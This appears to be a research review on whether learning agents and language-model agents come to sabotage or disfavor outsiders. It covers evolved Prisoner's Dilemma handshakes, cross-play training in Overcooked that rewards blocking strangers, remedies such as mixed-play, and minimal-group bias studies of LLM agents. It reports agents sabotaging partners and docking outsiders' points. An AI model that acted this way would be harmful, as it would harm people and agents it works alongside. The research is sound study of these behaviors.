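Agents that train only within their own population never meet outsiders, so they can't earn reward for attacking or sparing them. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behavior that earns reward during training, so these agents seem to have no way to develop either hostility or restraint toward outsiders.

### What self-play leaves open

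Suppose two agents behave identically in every situation that arises with their training partners but differ elsewhere. When a stranger approaches from an unusual direction, one agent ignores it and the other fires. Both earned the same return in training, so the learning algorithm had no basis for preferring either. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes a strong self-play policy as "under-specified at many states" and points out that it could contain a routine for recognizing and sabotaging outsiders while losing almost no reward with its own partner.

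Self-play doesn't directly train agents to recognise their own kind and attack others. What an agent does in unfamiliar situations depends on how its network generalises from familiar ones. This may differ between runs, so one run might produce agents that fire at strangers and another agents that avoid them. For most runs to show extra aggression toward strangers, something would have to push them in the same direction. Early training might do so, because every partner acts erratically at first and agents could learn that erratic players are easy targets. They might then fire at a stranger with odd habits even after they have stopped firing at familiar partners.

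Behavior that harms strangers can also be a side effect. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. Its usual partner keeps clear, so the two always finish their dishes, but a stranger who steps too close ruins the meal. The robot may have learned to stop because its training rewarded safety or because its training rewarded failing with strangers. The behavior is the same in both cases, so Wang and colleagues define sabotage by what the training objective rewards.

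Something similar happened when Sarkar and colleagues had 25 people play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with several trained agents. People complained that an agent trained by ordinary self-play often blocked their way, although its training had not rewarded it for obstructing anyone.

### Handshakes that evolved

Agents have a better chance of learning to tell insiders from outsiders if they meet both during training. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, evolved strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in populations that contained both. They scored each strategy by how often it took over a population in a Moran process, a simple model of evolution. In this process, all players play a match against each other. The simulation then copies one player, with a probability proportional to its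 total score, and removes a player at random. This repeats until only one strategy is left.

Each candidate started with half the population, and one of 150 other strategies had the other half. The candidates were finite state machines, which have a fixed set of internal states. The current state and the opponent's last move determine what the machine plays next and which state it enters. Knight and colleagues evolved three of them:

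| Strategy | Population size | States | Noise | Opening against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF1 | 12 | 16 | None | Cooperate, cooperate, defect |
| TF2 | 10 | 16 | None | Cooperate, defect, defect |
| TF3 | 8 | 8 | 1% | No handshake |

TF1 and TF2 developed handshakes that nobody had programmed. If the opponent makes the same opening moves as TF1, TF1 cooperates from then on, unless the opponent later defects. Of all the other strategies in the study, only one ever got TF1 to cooperate, and that took about 20 rounds. TF2 defects against nearly everyone except copies of itself. TF3 can cooperate with any strategy and defects permanently only after the other player has defected several times.

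An idealized version of TF1 shows how a handshake affects scores. It plays cooperate, cooperate, defect, then cooperates for the rest of the match if its opponent did the same and otherwise defects for the rest of the match. Two cooperators earn 3 points each per round, and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, it earns 5 and the other gets nothing. In a match of 200 rounds against a copy, the strategy earns 3 + 3 + 1 in the opening and 3 in each of the remaining 197 rounds, for a total of 598. Against a player that always cooperates, it earns 3 + 3 + 5 in the opening and 5 in each remaining round, for a total of 996, while its opponent earns 6.

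| Opponent | Handshake strategy earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 598 | 598 |
| Always cooperates | 996 | 6 |
| Cooperates until the other defects, then always defects | 208 | 203 |

The handshake loses few points, since two handshakers earn 598 each and two copies that simply cooperated throughout would earn 600 each. It protects an established group of handshakers but puts a lone handshaker at a disadvantage when it joins a group of another kind. If one player of the unforgiving kind in the last row joins 11 handshakers, the newcomer totals 11 × 203 = 2,233 points and each handshaker totals 10 × 598 + 208 = 6,188. If one handshaker joins 11 unforgiving players instead, it totals 2,288 points and they total 6,203 each.

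Knight and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. In populations of 14, a group of 13 TF1 players outlasted a single invader 99.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 95.9 percent for TF3. As lone invaders, however, TF3 ranked 16th of 164 strategies and TF1 ranked 46th.

Harming outsiders helped players in this experiment because a player's chance of being copied depended on its share of the total score, which it could raise by scoring more or by leaving its opponents with less. In the journal version, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) report that finite state machines trained only to maximize their own payoff didn't develop a handshake. They conclude that the evolutionary objective caused the handshakes. That objective can't be the whole explanation, since TF3 had the same one and developed no handshake.

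Noise may explain the difference. If every move has a 1 percent chance of coming out wrong, two copies have about a 6 percent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>6</sup>) of at least one error in their six opening moves. The idealized strategy would then treat its own copy as an enemy for the rest of the match. But TF3 also had half as many states and evolved in a smaller population, and there was only one machine for each setting. Knight and colleagues also note that earlier work produced a handshake that tolerates errors.

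An agent that uses a handshake recognizes others by their behavior instead of their ancestry. TF2 cooperates with two unrelated strategies that happen to open in a similar way. An outsider that copied the opening moves would get the same cooperation, at least at first.

### Rewarding agents for failing with others

Some training methods for neural-network agents reward failure with outsiders directly. Their designers want a varied set of partners that can prepare another agent to work with people. Ordinary self-play may produce many agents with the same convention, so these methods use cross-play minimization. They usually train agents one after another, and each new agent tries to maximize

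$$J(\pi_n, \pi_n) \;-\; \alpha \, J(\pi_n, \pi^*)$$

Here *J* is the expected return of a pair, *π<sub>n</sub>* is the new agent's policy, and *π*\* is the earlier agent it works best with. The weight *α* sets how strongly training penalizes success with that earlier agent. The new agent should then find a different way to play, such as carrying onions around the kitchen in the other direction.

An agent can also get a high score by checking whether its partner is its own kind and sabotaging the game if it isn't. Sarkar and colleagues illustrate this with a handshake in Overcooked. One cook puts a plate in a strange place. A partner from the same training run picks it up, and they start cooking. If the partner leaves the plate there, the cook sabotages the game. The cook and the partner it sabotages might otherwise cook in exactly the same way, so their low score together doesn't mean they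 have different conventions.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports sabotage in Cramped Room, one of the game's smallest kitchens. Agents trained by cross-play minimization scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 when their partners were swapped. When paired with an outsider, they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that the outsider couldn't finish a dish. They cooked well with their own partners, so incompetence can't explain the blocking.

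The harm can go beyond refusing to help. In another game, two players score by collecting coins of the same color. Lauffer and colleagues added a corner square that took 0.1 points from both players for every step either of them spent there. Agents trained with a form of cross-play minimization learned to use the square to cause large losses when paired with outsiders. The agents lost the same points themselves, but their training objective rewarded these losses.

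### Making sabotage expensive

Sarkar and colleagues' remedy is mixed-play. Each episode begins with a stretch of random length in which every action comes from either the new agent's policy or the earlier agent's. After that, the new agent's policy controls both players, and training rewards it for how well the two players do from then on. The agent may therefore see a failed handshake and then play with a copy of itself. An agent that responds to every failed handshake with sabotage loses reward in these episodes.

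Their full method, CoMeDi, adds the mixed-play return to the objective with a weight *β*. They tested different weights in Balance Beam, in which two players on a line of five spots take two turns and score a point whenever they land on the same spot. A player that steps off the line ends the game and incurs a penalty for both. These are the results for an agent trained to fail with one earlier agent:

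| Mixed-play weight *β* | Score with own kind (maximum 2) | Score with earlier agent | Outsider games in which a player stepped off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% |

Without mixed-play, the agent also lost points with its own kind. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to moves it made to establish a handshake. A mixed-play weight of 0.5 removed both problems. With a weight of 1, the agent played perfectly with the earlier agent in 24 percent of games, so it had partly gone back to the old convention.

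Mixed-play works only if repeating the handshake lowers the agents' reward. If agents can signal without losing reward, such as by sending a message that has no effect on the game, they can do so at every step to identify who they are playing with. They could then sabotage outsiders without risking their own reward, as Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge. Many grid worlds may let agents signal with almost no loss of reward, such as by turning on the spot when there is nothing nearby to collect.

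The method also failed in Lauffer and colleagues' tests. CoMeDi agents in Cramped Room scored 220 with their own kind and 2 with outsiders, and they blocked the plate dispenser just as agents trained without mixed-play did.

*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* replaces mixed-play with simulation. After an agent plays with an outsider, a model of the game can restart from any point in that episode with both players of the agent's own kind. CoMeDi gets only one such restart per mixed-play episode, so simulation creates many more chances for sabotage to reduce the agent's reward. If the game's rules aren't available for simulation, a neural network called a world model learns to predict what happens next.

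The paper measured sabotage in the game mentioned earlier, where agents are supposed to meet at one of four points but can end an episode by leaving the arena. Each method trained eight agents. With plain cross-play minimization, 59 percent of their episodes with earlier agents ended early. The share averaged 9 percent with CoMeDi and was 1.1 percent with simulated restarts. CoMeDi's first six agents never left the arena, but its eighth did so in 57 percent of episodes.

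These figures come from a version that used the game's true rules. The world-model version ran in Overcooked, and the paper reports only scores for it. In Cramped Room, its agents served an average of 10.23 dishes with their own kind and 0.43 with agents of another kind. The paper treats such gaps as evidence of different conventions. Lauffer and colleagues argue that this kitchen allows so little real variety that a very low score with outsiders points to sabotage. But they also trained a partner that cut a self-play agent's score from 240 to 4.6 by walking counterclockwise when the agent expected it to go clockwise. So even in this kitchen, a score near zero doesn't prove sabotage.

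Lauffer and colleagues' remedy is to require every agent to be a best response to some possible partner. Each agent trains to maximize its own reward alongside a manipulator, a partner that tries to steer it toward policies that fail with others. The manipulator can influence the agent only through its own play, and the researchers discard it after training. Agents trained this way scored 240 in Cramped Room both with their own kind and with each other.

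Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can meet that requirement by being a best response to one partner, yet still sabotage the game in situations that this partner never brings about. Their method requires that some partner could do well with the agent from any situation that came up in training, including those reached with an outsider. They tested it in a five-step game that either player can end at a loss to both. When training measured success only from the start of the game, the agent was almost certain to sabotage it in over a third of the 341 possible situations. With the stricter requirement, the probability of sabotage was close to zero in all of them.

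### Inferring what kind of player the other one is

Agents can also tell partners apart without a handshake, by watching how each one responds and adjusting within the episode, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained such agents on 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma matches. In their version, each player gets 1 point per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

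Each learning agent spent half its episodes with another learning agent and half with a simple bot. Each bot had five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. These probabilities were drawn at random for each bot, so the agents kept meeting new players. The agents received no label showing whether the other player was a bot or a learner.

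The learning agents came to cooperate with each other and to defect heavily against bots that didn't reciprocate. Without the bots, the learning agents defected against each other. They also defected against each other when every episode began by revealing the other player's type, including a bot's exact probabilities. Being able to recognize a fellow learner from the start therefore didn't lead them to favor it.

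Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation by breaking training into steps. They first trained an agent only with bots, and it learned to work out each bot's rule within the match and find the best reply. Then they froze this adaptive agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, getting its partner to keep cooperating while it took an unfair share of the points. The extorter averaged about 0.9 points per round with one learning method and about 1.25 with another. For example, an agent would average 1.25 if its partner always cooperated and it defected a quarter of the time. The partner would get 0.5, which is still better than the 0 from mutual defection.

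Finally, the researchers trained two extorters against each other. Each tried to push the other toward cooperation, and both became more cooperative. The cooperation was less stable with the second learning method, and some pairs later went back to defecting.

The extorter treated an agent from a separate training stage badly, but this doesn't show that it discriminates by origin. It had learned to exploit partners that adapt, and it tried the same thing when it met another extorter. An adaptive agent from its own run might have fared no better. Weis and colleagues didn't test their cooperative agents with learners from other runs, so we don't know whether those agents would cooperate with a stranger that adapts in the same way.

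### When training makes origin matter

Agents in these experiments learned to discriminate by origin when their training included outsiders and rewarded them for the outsiders' failure. Cross-play minimization rewards this failure explicitly, while the Moran process does so indirectly, because a strategy spreads faster if its rivals score less. Weis and colleagues' agents met many outsiders, but training rewarded each agent only for its own points, and they responded to how their partners played. Agents trained by ordinary self-play meet no outsiders, so they have no practice at discriminating by origin and no incentive to do it.

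Researchers could accidentally give agents an incentive to recognize their own population and attack others. If several populations train together and researchers keep copying whichever one scores highest against the rest, an agent that behaves this way would help its population survive, even if its own reward has no term for other groups. Selecting populations by how well they do when mixed with others, regardless of how much their rivals lose, should create less of this pressure.

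Most of the outsiders in these experiments weren't true strangers, because the agents had trained with them. Sarkar and colleagues ran a small test with real strangers in Balance Beam, using two bots they had written but not used in training. One bot prefers to move left and the other prefers to move right. The new agent had learned to fail with an earlier agent that played much like the right-moving bot. Without mixed-play, the new agent averaged −0.656 with the right-moving bot and 1.128 with the left-moving one. With a mixed-play weight of 0.5, it averaged 0.128 and 1.384. The score with the right-moving bot changed most, which suggests that some of the learned sabotage carried over to a stranger that resembled the earlier agent. The agent trained without mixed-play still cooperated fairly well with the left-moving bot, so it hadn't learned to turn on everyone outside its own run.

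## Do learning agents favor marked groups?

Learning agents can come to prefer players with a certain mark, such as a color or a group name, even when the mark no longer predicts how those players behave. In most experiments that show this, agents avoid outsiders or give them less instead of attacking them, and the rules often don't allow attacks.

### Behavior, markers and labels

A stranger can stand out by its behavior, such as walking clockwise around a kitchen, or by a visible marker, such as a purple body. It can also stand out by a stated label, such as a line in a language model's instructions that assigns the stranger to Group Green.

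An agent can respond only to marks it can perceive, and reinforcement learning gives it a reason to respond only to marks that predict reward. The Gathering agents described earlier saw every opponent in red, so they couldn't have learned to discriminate by color. A handshake, by contrast, works between players that look identical. An agent that avoids purple players because they cheated it in training may welcome an unfamiliar teal player, even one that moves oddly. A color bias is therefore poor evidence of how an agent would treat strangers from another training run, since they may look exactly like its partners.

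Familiarity can still turn into a color bias if familiar players share a color. In *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, agents that learned from raw pixels by reinforcement learning developed a bias based on arbitrary colors. The bias came from familiarity, as the agents learned to associate certain visual patterns with reward. Enough good experiences could undo the bias, but unlearning it took longer than acquiring it.

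### Choosing partners by color

Economists distinguish statistical discrimination, in which someone judges individuals by an easily seen trait that has correlated with the qualities that matter, from taste-based discrimination, in which someone simply prefers one group. Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) studied the statistical kind in *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, using a game in which six players race across a river to reach apples.

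Each boat needs two rowers, so players have to choose partners. A rower can paddle or flail. Paddling moves the boat quickly if both rowers do it. Flailing rarely moves the boat and takes half a point from a partner who is paddling. Every player is purple or teal and wears a badge, a small random pattern that identifies it for one episode, so an agent could remember who had rowed well.

The researchers trained some bots to paddle and others to flail, froze them, and trained each learner in a community of 20 bots. Every community had ten paddlers and ten flailers, and ten bots of each color. Only the link between color and behavior varied. In the most biased communities, all the bots of one color paddled and all the others flailed, while in the unbiased community, half the bots of each color paddled. Each learner then played 50 test episodes with bots it had never met, whose color did not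 predict their behavior.

To find out whether learners chose partners by color or by behavior, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues calculated a discrimination index:

$$D = |P_{pc} - P_{tc}| + |P_{pd} - P_{td}| - |P_{pc} - P_{pd}| - |P_{tc} - P_{td}|$$

*P* is the number of times the learner shared a boat with each kind of bot. The subscripts *p* and *t* stand for purple and teal, and *c* and *d* for cooperators, which paddle, and defectors, which flail. Suppose a learner rows 20 times with purple cooperators, 20 times with purple defectors and 5 times with each kind of teal bot. It is choosing by color, and its index is 15 + 15 − 0 − 0 = 30. If it rows 20 times with cooperators of each color and 5 times with defectors of each color, its index is −30. A learner that picks at random scores between −10 and 10 in 95 percent of cases.

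These are the average scores for learners with and without memory:

| Races per episode | Memory | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| 2 | Yes | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| 8 | No | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| 8 | Yes | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Only learners with memory relied on color less in the last race than in the first. The index also rose roughly in line with the bias of the training community. In the last race, learners from the unbiased community chose slightly more by behavior than by color. But no design learned to ignore color reliably, even with eight races to find a good partner.

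Relying on color can lose a player many points. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues compared strategies in a simple model in which two cooperators earn 3 points each and a cooperator paired with a defector earns nothing. If choosing the preferred color leads to a cooperator half the time, a player that always sticks with its choice averages 12 points over eight races, out of a maximum of 24. A player that leaves any partner who defects and tries another of the same color averages about 21. A player that watches everybody and then picks only cooperators averages 22.5. The trained agents behaved most like the first player, which always sticks with its choice.

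This isn't favoritism toward one's own group, because where purple bots paddled, teal learners had as much reason as purple ones to seek purple partners. There was also no third, neutral color, so the index can't separate seeking one color from avoiding the other. Agents couldn't attack each other, so the worst that could happen to a bot of the wrong color was to lose a partner. Learners did, however, flail or stop rowing when they ended up with a flailer.

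Statistical discrimination also requires experience with both groups, so agents that train only within their own population can't develop it toward outsiders.

### Treating outsiders as all alike

People find it harder to tell members of other groups apart than members of their own, a bias called outgroup homogeneity. *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (Montrey and Shultz, 2019) shows that this bias alone can divide a population, even if the groups are arbitrary and nobody prefers their own group.

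They simulated 1,000 individuals, each playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with ten neighbors. Cooperating costs a player *c* = 1 and gives the other player *b* = 3. Everyone carries one of two visible tags, assigned at random. From experience, each individual estimates *p*, the probability that a neighbor cooperates when it cooperates itself, and *q*, the probability that the neighbor cooperates when it defects. The estimate of *p* is

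$$p = \frac{n_{CC} + 1}{n_{CC} + n_{CD} + 2}$$

where *n<sub>CC</sub>* counts the rounds in which both cooperated and *n<sub>CD</sub>* the rounds in which only the neighbor defected. The formula for *q* is the same except that it uses the rounds in which the individual defected. The individual cooperates if *pb* − *c* > *qb*, which here means that *p* must exceed *q* by more than a third.

If individuals keep separate estimates for each neighbor, they first try defecting, learn that others defect in return, and settle at about 84 percent cooperation with both groups. Montrey and Shultz then gave each individual a single pair of estimates for the whole other group. A defection by one outsider then lowers the estimate for all of them, so the individual may start defecting against outsiders who did nothing wrong. Those outsiders in turn lower their estimate for everyone in the individual's group,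 and cooperation between the groups collapses. Within a group, a defection affects only the two players involved, who can return to cooperating.

Despite the paper's title, this looks more like worse treatment of outsiders than better treatment of insiders. Compared with the unbiased simulation, cooperation within groups persists while cooperation between groups breaks down. Defecting in this game denies outsiders a benefit but doesn't take anything from them.

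Raising the benefit of cooperation relative to its cost narrowed the difference, as did dividing the population into more groups. With 20 groups, having fewer neighbors also helped, because fewer of them belonged to the same outside group. Even cutting the number of neighbors to three didn't preserve cooperation between the groups when there were only two.

Trained agents with memory might make a similar mistake within an episode. If an agent can tell its training partners apart by their habits, but not strangers, a shot from one stranger could make it hostile to all of them. This is a conjecture, since the simulated individuals learn by an explicit rule that a neural network may not follow.

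### Groups with the bias built in

In some simulations, agents attack outsiders because the designers gave them a reason to. Volkmer and Alsabah (2022), in *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior*, programmed agents with five needs, including food, competence and affiliation, which is the need to belong. The agents choose among hard-coded plans based on which needs are low. They also rate each other from −1 to 1, and attacking another agent reduces the attacker's affiliation by a lot if the target is rated highly and by little or nothing if the rating is low.

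In a single group, agents attacked each other mainly at the start. Volkmer and Alsabah then added a second group and set the agents' first ratings of outsiders at about −0.9. Attacks increased, and most now targeted outsiders. The groups still mostly coexisted peacefully, and friendly contact between them developed in four of nine runs. With first ratings of about −0.5, there were fewer attacks and more friendly contact. The attacks did real damage to the victims within the game. However, the simulation shows only how a built-in dislike of outsiders affects behavior, not whether learning would create one.

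In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026), Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues also added a bias by hand, but they first checked what happens without it. They simulated 100 agents that exchange yes-or-no opinions. Each agent adjusts its own opinions and estimates how far it can trust every other agent. Agreement builds trust, and an agent that hears from someone it distrusts shifts its opinion the other way.

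Every agent has a label, A or B, that carries no information. Without a bias toward labels, the population still split into two camps that trusted their own members and distrusted the other side. Chance differences at the start decided which camp each agent joined, so the camps were unrelated to the labels.

Caticha and colleagues then made some agents biased. When a biased agent hears an opinion, it shifts its sense of how much it agrees, *h*:

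$$h^b = h + b\,\kappa_r\kappa_e$$

The receiver's label *κ<sub>r</sub>* and the speaker's label *κ<sub>e</sub>* are each +1 or −1, so their product is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. A positive bias *b* makes insiders seem more agreeable and outsiders less so. If enough agents had this bias, agents trusted insiders more than outsiders. Sometimes their opinions also aligned with the labels. A measure of this alignment, which can't exceed 1, reached 0.597 when every agent had a bias of 0.5. It was only 0.034 when half of them had a bias of 1, although agents still trusted insiders more. With a widespread negative bias, agents trusted outsiders more than insiders.

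So mutually distrustful camps can form without a marker, and a label matters only if something makes agents respond to it. The formula raises agreement with insiders by as much as it lowers agreement with outsiders, so the simulation can't show which of the two has more effect. The simulation also covers only distrust, because the agents have no way to harm each other.

### Language models and arbitrary groups

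Language models may pick up group biases from the human writing they learn from. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) looked for such biases in sentences models produce. According to Tech Policy Press' *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias*, models showed in-group solidarity and out-group hostility at about the average human level. Models tuned with human feedback showed less out-group hostility, while training on partisan text made models about five times more hostile to outsiders. The study measured what models write, and several experiments in 2026 went on to test how models treat others.

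Studies of this question mostly adapt the minimal-group experiment from social psychology, in which people assigned to meaningless groups tend to give more to members of their own group. Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, put 20 agents in each simulation, ten called Kappa and ten called Tilon. On each of 500 turns, an agent faces another agent chosen at random and picks an action: a compliment, cooperation, an alliance offer, a neutral response, gossip or criticism. The action changes a trust score that runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. For example, cooperation adds 0.20 and criticism subtracts 0.15.

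Lee tested six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Falcon, OLMo, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and ran 20 simulations of each model in each condition. With the labels hidden, trust in insiders and outsiders differed by less than 0.008 for every model. With the labels visible, agents trusted insiders more, by amounts ranging from 0.014 for OLMo to 0.100 for Qwen3. The standardized effects ranged from 0.84 to 4.52, but they compare matched simulations, so the usual benchmarks for small and large effects don't apply.

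Agents gave insiders more compliments or more cooperation, and gave outsiders more neutral responses. Gossip and criticism didn't increase in any model. For Falcon, average trust in insiders was 0.670 whether or not the labels were visible, while trust in outsiders fell from 0.672 with hidden labels to 0.624 with visible ones. This fits the definition of out-group hostility, because Falcon agents treated outsiders worse without treating insiders better. But they did so by being kind to outsiders less often, which a study that counted only hostile acts would have missed.

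When Lee increased competition by limiting how often agents could cooperate or offer an alliance, the bias didn't rise significantly in any model. A direct threat may matter more than scarcity. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) separately varied threats to material conditions and threats to values in societies of language-model agents, and identified the material threats as the driver of conflict.

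### When the other group is human

An experiment with negative payoffs comes closer to testing for harm. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), 64 agents divided points between an insider and an outsider by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Lower-numbered columns favor the insider, and higher-numbered ones favor the outsider. In one table, column 7 gives them 12 points each, while column 4 gives the insider 15 and the outsider 9. In another, column 7 gives neither any points, while column 5 gives the insider 4 and takes 5 from the outsider.

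The tables differ in how much the outsider loses for each point that the insider gains. These are the average columns that agents chose:

| Outsider's loss per point gained by the insider | Both recipients from one group | Insider and outsider, all agents | Insider and outsider, outsiders said to be human |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 6.7–6.8 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 | 6.8–6.9 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About 0.5 | 6.5–6.8 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

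Agents made an outsider lose points to benefit an insider, though they gained nothing themselves. Every table ties the insider's gain to the outsider's loss, so a single choice can't show which one was the agent's aim. Across tables, agents moved furthest from the middle when favoring the insider hurt the outsider least, which hints that hurting outsiders was not their main aim.

The bias disappeared when the instructions described the other group as human. It returned when Wang and colleagues used the agents' profiles or memories to make them falsely believe that the others weren't real people. The recipients behaved the same way in both cases, so the agents were responding entirely to what they believed about group membership.

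### Labels, costs and experience

Another paper by Lee, *Toward a Social Psychology of AI* (2026), also reports a human-like minimal-group bias in language-model agents. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, points out a weakness in published minimal-group studies of this kind. The agent divides points between others and can't keep any, so it gives up nothing by favoring its own group.

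Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies. In the main runs, eight agents in two arbitrary groups play ten rounds, and in each round every agent splits ten points between one insider and one outsider. The agents then make separate test decisions, either with or without a record of those rounds. Favoritism is the insider's points minus the outsider's. The table gives the results for five of the models:

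| Model | Effect of label alone, agent can't keep points | Effect of label alone, agent can keep points | Added by shared history, agent can keep points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Once giving required a sacrifice, a bare label had much less effect, and the agents' experience mattered more. That experience also affected how they treated strangers. When GPT-4.1 mini chose between two strangers, one from each group, the history added 3.49 points of favoritism. However, the size of these effects depends on the prompt's wording. A plain-prose version removed the history effect for GPT-4.1 mini, although nine stronger models showed one under all four wordings that Chen tried.

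Chen then replaced the real history with scripted ones, to find out what the agents were learning from it. These are the resulting levels of favoritism:

| Model | Each group favored itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favored the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 |
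| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

Most models copied whatever they had seen their group do, even when it favored the other side, which suggests they had no fixed preference for their own group. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions after real rounds, because it had seen only even splits, but it took sides after scripted rounds in which its group did. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity toward outsiders much more readily than favoritism toward insiders.

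An individual's record could also outweigh the group label. When one insider had been stingy to the agent and one outsider had been generous, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favored the insider. Some favoritism remained when Chen hid the group labels, but on 14 of the 15 models it fell to about zero once the recipients also had new names. The agents had been recognizing individuals by name and recalling what they or their group had done.

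The difference in points could reflect kindness to insiders, meanness to outsiders, or both, but the amounts that agents kept give some idea of how much each contributed. With a shared history, GPT-5.6 Terra gave the insider nearly all ten points. Without one, models kept at least 3.4 points for themselves, so Terra gave away at most 6.6. The insider got about 2.25 points more than the outsider, so the insider got at most about 4.4 and the outsider 2.2. History therefore raised the insider's share by more than 5 points and lowered the outsider's by at most about 2, leaving the outsider with nothing. The agent had no way to take away points the outsider already had.

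### Copies of the same model

For a language model, the nearest thing to a familiar partner may be another copy of itself. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether 12 open models treat their own family differently, using a neutral baseline that most of the other experiments lack. A model answers questions after seeing seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The participants have no group label, the model's own label or a different one. These are the shares of trials in which the model switched to the wrong answer:

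| Grouping | No labels | Own group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary colors | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family or GPT | 13.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% |

When groups were defined by arbitrary colors, models followed insiders about 3 percentage points more than unlabeled participants and followed outsiders about 9 points less. When groups were defined by model family, only the lower trust in outsiders was statistically significant. The penalty was much smaller for humans, as in the points experiment by Wang and colleagues. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, most of these effects shrank and were no longer significant.

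Distrusting an outsider's wrong answer harms nobody, and here it made the models more accurate. In the family comparison, the outsiders were always GPT models, so a model might discount GPT's answers in particular without discounting those of every other family. The researchers also scripted the answers, so models were reacting to a family name, not to how a copy of themselves would behave.

Experiments with actual copies have the opposite problem, because a different model also behaves differently, and that could explain why it is treated worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment described earlier, for example, large models turned against only one outsider, a small model that tended to defect. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) studies self-recognition in a repeated public goods game, where players choose how much to pay into a common pot. In the standard version, the worst a player can do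 to the others is contribute nothing, so the game could reveal a preference for one's own kind but not a readiness to attack anyone else.

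## How can a clash of conventions be told from a disposition to harm strangers?

A clash of conventions and a disposition to harm strangers can produce the same familiarity gap. In ordinary play, strangers differ from training partners in both habits and origin, so to tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to change one of these and keep the other fixed.

Watching agents isn't enough to tell why they act as they do, as Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) show in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*. They trained two agents to find a reward pill in one arm of a T-shaped maze. One agent trained only in mazes where the pill was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. The other trained with every combination of floor and side. In mazes that followed the first agent's pattern, both agents found the pill about 99 percent of the time.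 When the researchers placed the pill independently of the floor, the second agent still found it 99.6 percent of the time, but the first found it only about half the time, because it had learned to follow the floor. Similarly, an agent that shoots strangers may be responding to the fact that they are strangers or to a habit that strangers usually have.

### What a disposition is

A disposition is a stable pattern in the probabilities that a trained policy gives to actions across actual and hypothetical situations, whether or not the policy has feelings. The policy gives every action a probability in every situation its network could receive, including situations that never come up, just as a sugar cube is soluble even if it never gets wet.

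An agent has a disposition to harm strangers if it is more likely to harm them than familiar partners when their behavior, the situation and the gain from harm are the same. With *K* pairs of matched situations, the average difference is

$$D \;=\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\,\pi(\text{fire} \mid h_k^{S}) - \pi(\text{fire} \mid h_k^{F})\,\right]$$

Here *π*(fire | *h*) is the probability that the agent fires at its partner after history *h*, everything the agent has observed so far. The two histories in a pair differ only in a cue that identifies the partner as a stranger (*S*) or familiar (*F*). If, in three situations, the agent fires at strangers with probabilities 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02, and at familiar partners with probabilities 0.10, 0.02 and 0, then *D* is (0.20 + 0.08 + 0.02)/3 = 0.10.

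The agent must be able to perceive a difference between the histories. A frozen policy gives the same action probabilities when it receives the same observations, so if a stranger looks and acts exactly like a familiar partner, *D* is zero for any agent. "The same behavior" therefore has to mean the same in everything that affects the players' rewards, such as where the partner walks, what it eats and whom it shoots. The perceptible difference can be a color, a name or a harmless movement such as turning on the spot.

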